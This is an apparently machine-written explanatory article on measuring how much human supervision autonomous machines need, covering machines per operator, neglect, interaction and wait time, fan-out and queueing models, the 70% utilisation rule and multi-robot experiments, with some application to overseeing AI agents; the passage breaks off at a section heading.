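# Measuring how much supervision autonomous machines need: machines per operator and time between interventions

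## What supervisory load is and how it is expressed in numbers

Supervisory load is the amount of attention a person must give to the largely autonomous machines they oversee. Engineers usually express it as either the number of machines per person or the time a machine runs between human interventions. Both measures grew out of research on ground robots and military drones. Researchers and companies now apply the same ideas to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages.

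Suppose one person in a hospital watches ten delivery robots on a screen. Each robot plans its own route, steers around trolleys and calls the lift. Occasionally a robot can't get past a locked door or a blocked corridor, so the person looks through its camera, works out what is wrong and sends it another way. This person is the operator, a term that also covers someone overseeing AI agents. An intervention is any human act that changes what a machine does, including sending a new route, giving an instruction, making a correction, answering a question, refusing to approve something or stopping the machine. Watching the screen is not an intervention, even though it may take up most of the shift.

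The machine-to-operator ratio is the number of machines per operator, and it depends on which machines are counted. If a hospital has one operator on duty and owns fourteen robots, with ten in service and six moving at a given moment, the ratio could be 14, 10 or 6. The choice matters a lot for robotaxi fleets, where some of the vehicles are parked or charging at any time. The ratio includes only operators on duty, because a control room that is open day and night needs several employees to staff one position.

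### Where the question came from

Interest in the ratio of machines to operators began with machines that each needed more than one person. The Predator and the Shadow, two American military drones, each required a crew of two (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, 2007). A pilot typically handled navigation while a second person managed the cameras and other sensors, according to *Teams*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction. The armed forces wanted to save staff by having one person control several aircraft, and a 2005 roadmap from the Office of the Secretary of Defense called for research into the conditions under which a single pilot could do so.

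AI agents have revived the question in offices. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report that by August 2026 interactive agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and the researchers call human attention the bottleneck. The ratio of hours doesn't show how many agents anyone was watching at once. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) puts the number a person can keep track of at "perhaps fewer than ten", but this is an opinion, not a measurement. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a field of study on how to organise and oversee agents, starting from decades of research on human management.

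### Supervisory control

The hospital operator's job is called supervisory control, a term that goes back to the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan at MIT. In Sheridan's account, a computer runs the machine's control loop by reading the sensors, comparing the result with a goal and correcting the movement, many times a second if necessary. The person stays outside that loop, giving the computer a new goal or program from time to time and receiving feedback in between. Someone who steers a robot with a joystick is inside the loop and can hardly look away. Sheridan developed the idea for underwater work, and Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms.

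Cummings and colleagues divide the control of a drone into nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the next guides it along its route and around danger areas, and the outermost manages the mission. A further loop runs alongside these and monitors the vehicle's health. In a hospital robot, the equivalent loops would keep its wheels on course, choose corridors and decide which delivery goes first. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so an operator who has to steer has little attention left for anything else. The number of machines per operator therefore means little unless we know which loops the operator has to handle.

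In remote assistance, a person advises a self-driving vehicle from a distance while the vehicle keeps control of its own driving. For example, the assistant may tell a car that it can pass a stopped lorry on the left, and the car then plans and carries out the manoeuvre. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a data link, and so can handle only one vehicle at a time.

A supervisor plans, programs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses faults, intervenes and learns from experience. Logs record instructions and interventions but little of the monitoring, which is much of the reason supervisory load is hard to measure from records.

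### Consent and exception

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person does everything, at levels 2 and 3 the computer offers a choice of actions, and at levels 4 and 5 it suggests a single action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and at levels 7 to 10 it decides and acts without the person.

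Levels 4 and 5 use management by consent, and level 6 uses management by exception. Suppose a hospital robot proposes to take the staff lift. Under management by consent, it waits until the operator agrees, while under management by exception it announces the plan, waits perhaps fifteen seconds and goes unless the operator objects. Management by consent requires the operator to decide on every proposal, so the work grows with the number of robots and how often each one makes a proposal. Management by exception removes most of that work because the operator doesn't have to respond to acceptable proposals.

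The two arrangements also differ when nobody is paying attention. With consent, all ten robots soon halt and everyone notices, whereas with exception they carry on as they would if an attentive operator had no objections. A veto can also be of little use to an operator who is present. The US Army's Patriot missile system operated by exception in the Iraq war and gave its operators about fifteen seconds to reject a computer's decision to fire. Cummings and colleagues recount how it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training on a very complex system.

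AI agents use looser forms of both arrangements. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks its user to approve each action, which is management by consent. Users can switch to automatic approval and interrupt when they see something wrong, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* uses "management by exception" to mean that a coordinating program works through a backlog and a person steps in only when something fails. This setup is looser than level 6, which requires the machine to announce an action and wait a set time for a veto.

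### Neglect time, interaction time and wait time

If a hospital robot runs for 28 minutes on average before it needs help, and the operator then takes 2 minutes to get it going again, its neglect time is 28 minutes and its interaction time is 2 minutes. Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the machine back to that level.

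In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot's effectiveness as a curve that declines as time passes since a person last attended to it. Neglect time ends when effectiveness falls to a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold gives the same machine a longer neglect time. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings, because a simple robot gets stuck sooner where there are more obstacles in a given area. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the place where it will need help. A slower hospital robot would therefore interrupt its operator less often but make fewer deliveries.

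Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and picking the one to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. Checking and recalling take almost no time with one robot, but with ten they may take longer than working out the solution, so interaction time depends on the size of the group as well as on the robot.

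Wait time begins when a robot needs help and does not get it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, trace it to two main causes. The operator may be busy with another machine, so that a queue forms, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong. They also count the time a vehicle waits while the operator is thinking about it, but treat this as part of interaction time. Trouble can start suddenly, as when an engine fails, or gradually, as when a navigation system slowly drifts, in which case the operator has no obvious moment to look.

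Noticing a problem depends on situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator may see that robot 7 has stopped but not realize that it is blocking a fire door, or may realize this but not foresee that two more robots are about to arrive behind it. Situation awareness can drop when the workload is heavy, because too many things compete for attention, or when it is very light, because the operator becomes bored and complacent.

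Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions to agents waiting for human input. In these cases, the agent has stopped and asked. An agent that has gone wrong and keeps working also counts as waiting for help, but its wait would not appear as a delay in a log.

### How long a machine could run and how long it did run

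Neglect time is how long an operator could leave a machine alone. The intervention interval is the time, distance or number of steps that the machine actually ran between one intervention and the next, and it can be longer or shorter than the neglect time.

The intervention interval is shorter when operators step in early. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without any user, by placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a random goal and timing it until it reached the goal or stopped making progress. The results did not match how people used the robots. Videotapes showed users redirecting a robot before it ran into a dead end, and giving short tasks to robots they did not trust with long ones. Olsen and Wood switched to "activity time", which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. This comes close to the intervention interval,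 and it depends on the user as much as on the robot. It does not imply that the user looked away, since someone who doubts a robot's distance meter may watch the robot for the whole trip.

The interval between interventions is longer than neglect time when a machine in trouble keeps running. Two hospital robots might each log 40 minutes without an intervention, even though one had no difficulties and the other took a wrong turn after 10 minutes, then circled the wrong ward for half an hour while the operator looked at something else. A long interval can therefore mean that the machine is reliable or that nobody was looking, and so can a high machine-to-operator ratio.

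For Claude Code, Anthropic measures turn duration, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may do the same work faster, and an agent that divides a job among several sub-agents finishes sooner, so turn duration can fall while the amount of unsupervised work stays the same or grows. Counting steps would remove the effect of speed, but someone would have to define a step. Turn duration also differs from the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is based on how long a task would take a skilled person. The model itself may run for much less time.

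### Number assigned, capacity, busyness and quality of oversight

An employer or a regulator decides how many machines a person is responsible for. The hospital's operator may have ten robots because that is how many the hospital bought. The usual measure of how many one person can manage is fan-out, the estimated number of machines that one person can supervise effectively at once. In the simplest formula, fan-out depends only on neglect time and interaction time. The hospital's neglect time of 28 minutes and interaction time of 2 minutes would give a fan-out of fifteen robots.

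According to *Teams*, fan-out is an upper bound for robots that are all of the same kind and work independently of each other, and serves only as a guideline for designers. Cummings and Mitchell likewise present their refined version as a limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a given person will manage. Figures from different studies are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as controlling a machine and give their operators different amounts of automation. *Teams* also mentions a proposal to ask instead how many people a fixed number of robots needs, with people handing robots over to each other as the work changes. This approach suits a control room with several operators better than a fixed allotment of robots for each person.

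Utilisation measures how busy an operator is, as the share of working time spent on tasks. If ten hospital robots each need 2 minutes of help every half hour, the operator is busy for 20 of those 30 minutes, and utilisation is about 67%. Cummings and Mitchell call utilisation a gross measure because it combines different kinds of interaction. Utilisation may be low because the robots rarely need help or because the operator rarely checks whether they do.

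None of these numbers measures how well the person oversees. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer present does not make oversight reliable, and that current agent systems give people few of the means they need to oversee them. For example, two hospital operators could each supervise ten robots at 67% utilisation. One uses the remaining third of the time to check the camera pictures and finds a robot delivering medicine to the wrong ward, while the other responds promptly to every robot that calls for help but never looks at the rest.

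These two operators differ in their detection rate, the share of a machine's errors that the operator notices in time to act. This rate is hard to calculate from ordinary records because an error that everybody missed may not appear in them, which leaves the total unknown. In a seeded test, someone secretly places a known fault in the operator's normal work, such as a wrong ward number in one robot's delivery list, and records whether the operator catches it before the robot arrives. The tester knows how many faults were placed and can count how many the operator caught. The result applies to faults like those in the test, and an operator who learns of the test will probably look harder than usual.

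## Models that estimate how many machines one person can supervise

The earliest models of supervisory capacity use only how long a machine can run alone and how long a person needs to correct it. Later models add the time machines spend waiting for help and the operator's beliefs about what the machines can do, and each addition has tended to lower the estimate of how many machines one person can supervise.

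Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples moves its delivery robots to an older building with more locked doors. Their neglect time falls from 28 minutes to 10, while interaction time stays at 2 minutes.

### Attention demand and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's attention demand as the fraction of the operator's time that it takes up. With IT for interaction time and NT for neglect time:

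attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

Each hospital robot goes through a 12-minute cycle, with 2 minutes of help and 10 minutes alone, so its attention demand is 2/12, or one sixth. The other five sixths are free time, which the operator can spend on other robots. Fan-out is the inverse of attention demand:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

For the hospital, this gives 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots. A car's neglect time is close to zero, so its attention demand is close to 1 and a person can drive only one car at a time.

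*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the "plus one". If each robot can run alone for 10 minutes and each interaction takes 2 minutes, the operator can attend to five other robots before returning to the first, making six in total. With a seventh, the first robot's performance would drop below the acceptable level before the operator got back to it.

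Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking, and nobody can tell from a log whether a person looking at a screen is planning a route or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest giving the operator a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and using progress on it to estimate how much free time the robot leaves. If FT is the fraction of time that is free, then IT = NT × (1 − FT) / FT, which for the hospital gives 10 × (1/6) / (5/6) = 2 minutes. Because progress on a second task only approximates free time, they use the result to compare interfaces rather than as a true number of minutes.

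In the formula, fan-out rises when neglect time gets longer or interaction time gets shorter, but changing one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but the instructions would be slow to write. If it ran for an hour and each set of instructions took 15 minutes to write, fan-out would be 60/15 + 1 = 5, lower than for the simpler hospital robots.

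Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort of finding one that needs help to grow logarithmically or linearly with that number, and faster still if the operator looks for the best robot to help. Software can choose the robot, but a program that ranks robots by lack of progress may keep sending the operator to one with a broken wheel. The operator must still work out the chosen robot's situation, and Olsen and Goodrich think this step is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If working with six robots adds 30 seconds to each interaction, the hospital's fan-out falls to 10/2.5 + 1 = 5.

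### Activity time

Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time, the time a robot stays active after a command, partly because neglect times measured without users came out too high. Another reason was that a robot may or may not keep working while the operator deals with it, and they had no good measure of this overlap. If O is the share of interaction time during which the robot is also active, then:

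activity time = O × IT + NT

fan-out = activity time / IT

A car moves almost the whole time someone is steering it, so O is about 1. Its activity time is roughly equal to its interaction time, so fan-out is also about 1. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup, so O is 0, but it may then run for months.

Combining the two equations gives fan-out = NT/IT + O. This matches Olsen and Goodrich's formula when the robot works throughout the interaction, and is one lower when the robot stands still. A hospital robot stuck at a locked door is standing still, so its activity time is 10 minutes and its fan-out is 5. Olsen and Goodrich's formula gives 6 for the same situation because it counts all six robots the operator is responsible for, including the one that isn't moving.

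Activity time is easy to log, but interaction time can't be observed directly. Olsen and Wood gave people more robots than they could use, took the average number of active robots as the fan-out, and divided activity time by it to get interaction time. This calculation assumes that fan-out equals activity time divided by interaction time, so it can't also serve as evidence for that equation. To test the equation, they checked whether robots with different intelligence but the same interface produced the same interaction time. They mostly did, except when fan-out was close to 1.

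### Adding wait time

The formulas so far assume that the operator reaches each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add wait time, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

WT is the time spent in a queue plus the time before the operator notices a problem. If hospital robots wait 2 minutes on average, fan-out falls from 6 to 10/4 + 1 = 3.5. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, including the waits lowered the estimates by 36% to 67%.

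Cummings and Mitchell put waits in the denominator because a wait begins only after neglect time has run out, when the interaction should already have started. For the machine, a wait has the same effect as a longer interaction. But the operator spends that time helping another machine, so the formula counts the same minutes twice, once as the second machine's interaction and again as the first machine's wait. This gives a more cautious limit than the original formula, but it no longer measures only how much work fits into the operator's time.

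### One operator as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides a way to calculate the wait time in the formula. A standard model has one repairer looking after a fixed number of machines. It assumes that running times and repair times follow exponential distributions, so a robot is equally likely to need help in the next minute no matter how long it has been running. In this example, the operator also notices every problem immediately and helps robots in the order they stop.

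Take four hospital robots. The calculation gives each possible number of stopped robots a weight, starting with a weight of 1 for none. Each further weight is the previous one multiplied by the number of robots still running and by IT/NT, which is 0.2:

- One stopped: 1 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.8
- Two stopped: 0.8 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.48
- Three stopped: 0.48 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.192
- Four stopped: 0.192 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.0384

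The five weights add up to 2.51. All four robots are therefore running at once for 1/2.51, or 40%, of the time, and the operator is busy for the other 60%. At 2 minutes per request, the operator handles about 0.30 requests a minute, so each of the four robots gets help once every 13.3 minutes. It runs for 10 of those minutes and receives help for 2, which leaves 1.3 minutes of waiting.

With six robots, the weights are 1, 1.2, 1.2, 0.96, 0.576, 0.230 and 0.046, which add up to 5.21. The operator is busy 81% of the time, each robot's cycle lasts 14.85 minutes, and the average wait is 2.85 minutes. The last column below shows the result of using each wait in Cummings and Mitchell's formula.

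| Robots assigned | Operator busy | Average wait (minutes) | Robots running, on average | Fan-out with this wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.85 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The original formula allowed six robots, which would work if one stopped exactly every 2 minutes. The operator would always be busy and no robot would wait. When robots stop at random, sometimes none needs help and sometimes three need it at once, and the operator can't use idle time to help robots that haven't stopped yet. Going from four robots to six adds only one running robot on average. Adding more robots could never keep more than five running, because the operator can handle at most one request every 2 minutes.

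The last column also shows that the wait-time formula is circular, because wait time depends on how many robots the operator has, which is the number the formula is supposed to estimate. With two robots, the waits are short and the formula gives more than five. With six, the waits are long and it gives about three. The estimate matches the number assigned only at four robots. A wait time measured with one team size therefore can't simply be used in the formula to find the limit for another.

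Suppose each stopped robot also goes unnoticed for 2 minutes on average before it joins the queue. The number assigned and the estimate then agree at about three robots instead of four. If the operator keeps all four, utilisation falls from 60% to 53%, because robots make no requests while they sit unnoticed. Someone who saw only the utilisation figures would conclude that this operator had more time to spare than an attentive one.

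In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) of NASA apply a simpler queue to one pilot who makes radio calls for several air taxis. In their model, requests arrive at the same average rate however many are already waiting, and the queue can grow without limit. The average wait is IT × ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation. For an operator who is busy 81% of the time with 2-minute tasks, that is about 8.4 minutes, nearly three times the wait in the six-robot example. The wait is shorter for the robots because a stopped robot makes no new requests until the operator has helped it. An air taxi keeps flying and reaches the next checkpoint whether or not the pilot has caught up, so the simpler queue suits radio calls better than stuck robots.

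Saephan and Sadler took their service times from an earlier simulation in which 12 licensed pilots each handled four or twelve air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. A northbound flight involved seven calls to controllers. Across 1,075 usable exchanges, a call took 14.6 seconds on average with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. They acknowledge that the model's assumptions are restrictive, and the assumption that service times are exponentially distributed doesn't fit their data. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its mean, but the calls with four aircraft had a standard deviation of only 5.8 seconds. A standard correction for this lower variability shortens the predicted waits by about 42%.

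They also cite a NASA working group's suggestion that workload depends more on the number of exceptions needing a person than on the number of aircraft. This is consistent with the fan-out formula, by which twelve robots with a neglect time of 22 minutes place the same average demand on the hospital's operator as six with a neglect time of 10 minutes.

### The 70% rule of thumb

A common rule of thumb is that performance gets worse once an operator's utilisation, the share of time they are busy, exceeds 70%. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces the rule to Schmidt (1978), who used a queueing model and simulations of air traffic control and found that the average delay to tasks rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting cruise missiles did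 significantly worse above 70%. A 2010 study of people controlling several drones with the help of planning software found a similar effect.

Queueing theory predicts that delays rise steeply as utilisation increases, but with no threshold at 70%. In the simpler queue, the average wait is equal to one interaction time at 50% utilisation, 2.3 at 70%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. The acceptable wait depends on what the machines are doing. A 5-minute wait may not matter for a robot carrying laundry, but it could for one carrying blood to an operating theatre.

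Lee and colleagues found no threshold in their own experiment either. They had 28 people from a university community set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. A wrong or late choice counted as an error. Work periods of 75 to 240 seconds alternated with breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds, in four patterns that all averaged about 90% utilisation. Within each period, utilisation started low after the break and then climbed. The chance of an error rose linearly with utilisation, from about 28% at one third to about 36% at 90%. The rise didn't carry over from one period to the next. Because utilisation and time since the last break increased together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

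Very different working patterns can also have the same average utilisation. Lee and colleagues point out that 70% utilisation over 20 minutes could mean 14 minutes of continuous work and a 6-minute break, or two rounds of 7 minutes' work and 3 minutes' rest. Their four patterns produced nearly identical error rates, but none lasted longer than four and a half minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether an operator can work at 90% utilisation for a whole shift.

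Saephan and Sadler add a lower limit, citing research in which drone pilots also performed worse below 40% utilisation. In the hospital example, only three or four robots would keep the operator between 40% and 70%. A fifth robot would take utilisation to 72%, but the evidence for the rule isn't precise enough to treat 72% as unsafe and 70% as safe. It is still a reason to leave the operator some spare time, since six robots would keep the operator busy 81% of the time.

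### Machines that differ or depend on one another

For mixed fleets, which require a different calculation, Crandall and colleagues compare each robot's neglect time with the time the operator needs for the rest of the team. The team is infeasible if any robot's performance would drop below its acceptable level before the operator returned to it.

Suppose the hospital has four of its usual robots and one older model that can run for only 5 minutes and needs 3 minutes of help. Averaged over all five, neglect time is 9 minutes and interaction time is 2.2 minutes, so the basic formula gives a fan-out of 5.1, which suggests that one operator can supervise the whole team. But one round of help for the other four robots takes 8 minutes, and the older robot stops after 5. Returning to it more often wouldn't solve the problem, because the older robot needs 3/8 of the operator's time and each of the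 others needs 1/6, for a total of 104%.

In Crandall and colleagues' model, a robot's performance keeps falling for a while after the operator switches to it, because the operator first has to understand its situation. To keep performance above the acceptable level, the operator must therefore switch before neglect time runs out. Switching is harder when the robots are of different types, because the operator has to remember what each type can do as well as what each robot was doing.

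All these calculations require the robots to be independent. Crandall and colleagues define this as meaning that one robot can't do another's job and that its performance doesn't depend on the others. Two robots pushing a hospital bed together aren't independent, because if one stops, the other has to stop too, even though nothing is wrong with it.

Coordination demand extends the model to robots that must work together. It is the share of a robot's neglect time that the operator must spend keeping other robots in step with it. If a robot can run unattended for 10 minutes but the operator spends 4 of them adjusting its partner, coordination demand is 40%, and only 6 minutes remain for anything else. When a person drives two robots by hand to move a bed, coordination demand reaches 100%, because the bed stops as soon as the operator neglects either robot. Making each robot more autonomous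 may not help much here, since the operator's work comes from coordinating them.

Groups can also make supervision easier if one command reaches many robots. The usual fan-out formula applies only where each robot needs its own share of the operator's attention. It gives a fan-out of one for a robot with no autonomy, because such a robot has no neglect time. But *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which studied large swarms of simple robots without autonomy, found some tasks in which performance did not level off as the number of robots grew.

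### Why a few averages don't predict team performance

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested whether measurements from a team of one size could predict how many robots a person can supervise. They argue that a useful prediction needs information about how well the operator interacts with a robot, how well a robot performs when left alone, and how well the operator divides attention among the robots. The basic fan-out formula does not include how well the operator divides attention.

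In their experiment, 12 people each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had 8 minutes to fetch objects from a maze whose layout was unknown at the start. When a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States. This task stood in for identifying something on camera. Any robot still in the maze at the end was lost, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

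Performance was best with four to six robots. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off, but teams of six and eight lost more robots than teams of two and four. The best team size therefore depended on the scoring. If each lost robot had counted as much as ten objects, a smaller team would probably have scored best.

Crandall and Cummings then compared four ways of predicting this result:

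- **Average number of active robots.** The estimate rose with the size of the team they had measured, and reached about four when they used data from eight robots.
- **NT/IT + 1.** This also rose with team size, and fell within the correct range only when they used data from six or eight robots.
- **The formula with wait time.** The estimates were fairly consistent across team sizes, but too low.
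- **A method that also uses each robot's average performance.** It gave three robots when they used data from teams of two, four or eight, and five when they used data from teams of six.

The basic formula failed mainly because neglect time rose sharply in larger teams instead of staying fixed. Interaction time differed by only 2.3 seconds between teams of two and eight. People with two robots had time to intervene and often changed a route before the robot had finished it, while people with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. People with larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, so the trips took longer. A designer relying on measurements from an operator with two robots would therefore have underestimated how many that person could handle.

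Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have helped at each moment, and compared this with the robot the operator chose. Operators chose the right robot less often as the number of robots grew.

Averages also leave out variation. Two robots may both have an average neglect time of 10 minutes, although one always stops after 10 minutes and the other is equally likely to stop after 1 minute or 19. The second is much harder for an operator to plan around. Crandall and Cummings therefore built a simulation that used the full range of robot performance they observed, along with how long people took to choose a robot and which one they chose. Its predictions followed the actual trends in objects collected and robots lost, but were slightly pessimistic. They were less accurate for team sizes far from the one measured, and data from two-robot teams were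 the least useful. More detailed measurements helped, but people's behaviour still changed with the number of robots.

### What the robot can do and what the operator believes

Neglect time measured in actual use depends on both the robot's ability and the operator's judgement of it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by modelling how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the operator estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate grows.

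In the hospital example, a wrong estimate in either direction causes problems. If the robots can run for 10 minutes but the operator trusts them for only 6, the operator returns to each one after 6 minutes. At 2 minutes per visit, four robots fill the operator's time, although the operator could have supervised six by waiting the full 10 minutes. If the operator believes the robots can run for 14 minutes, each one stands idle for 4 minutes before help comes. An average of only 4.5 of the six robots are then working, counting those the operator is helping. These figures come from simple arithmetic on the cycle times, not from the equations of Perkins and colleagues, but they show the kind of loss that the new model describes.

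*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a simulation, based on escape rooms, built to measure the two times separately. Players send robots to find keys and carry them to locks. Each time they give a robot a task, they estimate how long it will work alone. They can't watch all the robots continuously, and instead see projected positions and countdown timers based on their own estimates. The simulation calculates the robot's true independent time from its speed and the distance it has to travel.

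A second version adds walls, other traffic and robots that can plan routes and work through a list of tasks. If the player interrupts a robot, the simulation estimates its true independent time by adding the time it had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned path. Heavy traffic could make the estimate of the remaining time wrong.

The validation study in *Fan-Out Revisited* found that the new model was more accurate than the two most common fan-out models, which both overestimated how many robots people kept active. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) again found the new model more accurate, in a setting with more uncertainty about the surroundings and the robots' behaviour. It also found that the new model's estimates, unlike those of the older models, stay within a limit when researchers correct for measurement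 error.

This pattern differs from Crandall and Cummings's results, where the formula with wait time gave estimates that were too low. The studies used different tasks and measures of success. Crandall and Cummings looked for the team size with the best score, while the escape-room simulation counts active robots and treats any activity as acceptable performance. A robot carrying the wrong key to a door therefore counts the same as one carrying the right key. The new model may predict how many robots people keep moving without predicting how well the job gets done. The timers also remind players when to return to a robot, which many real operators would have to remember themselves.

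*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the approach to commands given to whole groups of robots. Across three experiments, fan-out depended on how well the operator's pattern of attention matched the robots' abilities, as well as on the robots' autonomy. Group commands allowed larger teams but made it harder for the operator to see and direct individual robots, so a high fan-out achieved this way may leave the operator knowing less about each one.

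### Assumptions the models share

Nearly all these models assume that one person deals with one machine at a time and that each interaction succeeds. In practice, an operator may send a robot down another blocked corridor and have to start again. If a quarter of attempts failed and each failure required one more full attempt, the hospital's interaction time would rise from 2 minutes to about 2.7, and its fan-out would fall from 6 to about 4.8, without counting any waiting time.

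These models also assume that there is enough useful work for every machine. Olsen and Wood use the term task saturation for cases where extra robots add nothing because too few targets are left to find or there is too little room to move. Few robots may then be active because work is short, even though the operator could have handled more.

The formulas account for how long each period lasts but not what happens during it, so a 2-minute wait has the same effect on fan-out whether the robot is standing in an empty corridor or blocking a fire door. Cummings and Mitchell's model includes the time that problems go unnoticed, but measuring that time requires knowing when each problem began. Researchers running a simulation know this because they created the problem, but there may be nobody in a working hospital who does.

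Finally, in these models, a machine that is running acceptably needs no attention. Olsen and Wood count looking over all the robots as part of interaction time, but only to choose which one to help next. An operator who also checks robots that seem to be working has less time for the others. If the hospital's operator spent 1 minute checking each robot during its 12-minute cycle, as well as 2 minutes helping it, the operator could supervise four robots instead of six.

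## Experiments with people supervising several robots

In experiments, one person has supervised from a single drone to more than a hundred real and simulated robots. The number depends mainly on which decisions the person must make, how often something goes wrong and how the researchers define success. Most of the studies used simulators and had fewer than 50 participants, so they are better evidence of what makes supervision harder than of how many machines one person can safely supervise.

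### Races with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested their fan-out formula with a computer game in which players sent robots through a maze to find targets. The map stayed dark wherever no robot had been. A player dragged a marker to a spot on the map, and the robot tried to get there. All the robots had the same controls but dealt with obstacles differently. "Simple" robots stopped at the first obstacle. "Bounce" robots bounced off and kept trying to get closer to the goal, but dead ends trapped them. "Plan" robots could see a short way ahead and find a route around nearby obstacles.

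Early trials went badly for reasons unrelated to the robots. When all the robots started in one corner, they crowded each other and players attended only to those in front, so Olsen and Wood spread them around the edge of the maze. Some of the paid students also made little effort, and videotapes showed that they could easily have handled more robots. Olsen and Wood then had eight people race each other in one room, with cash prizes for the first three. Fan-out rose and became more uniform, so it depends on a person's motivation as well as on the robots and the controls.

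In the first competition, each player ran eight races with 18 robots and 10 targets. The table gives the fan-out for each kind of robot, with the "interaction effort" in brackets. This is Olsen and Wood's name for the interaction time they calculated from fan-out, which they treat as a score without units.

| Conditions | Simple | Bounce | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% obstacles, large screen | 1.46 (3.06) | 2.94 (2.77) | 5.11 (2.88) |
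| 22% obstacles, large screen | 1.84 (2.88) | 3.36 (3.38) | 9.09 (2.69) |
| 35% obstacles, small screen | 1.12 (4.48) | 2.47 (3.47) | 3.97 (3.63) |

In the first row, fan-out more than triples from the simple robots to the plan robots, while the effort stays near 3. This fits the formula, because the controls were identical and only the time a robot could work between commands changed. In the second row, fewer obstacles raise the fan-out of the plan robots from 5.11 to 9.09. A hospital that tested its robots in empty corridors could therefore badly overestimate how many one person could supervise on a crowded ward.

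For the third row, Olsen and Wood reduced the screen from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600 pixels, so players had to scroll. Effort rose by 46% for the simple robots and by about 25% for the other two kinds. A poor display can therefore cancel part of the gain from better robots.

Another competition varied the robots' speed. When simple robots moved three times as fast, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so players couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. With bounce robots, a fivefold increase in speed cut fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, and effort also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in effort to the smaller number of active robots, which left players with less to check and remember.

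The experiment had only eight players, so the lack of a significant difference in effort between kinds of robot is weak evidence that there was none. The simulated robots also never crashed or broke down, so players had less reason to watch them than the operator of a real fleet would. Finally, a robot can be active without being useful. Olsen and Wood considered adding robots until the results stopped improving, but rejected this because many people would have had to repeat long tasks with every team size.

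### Four drones and the problems nobody noticed

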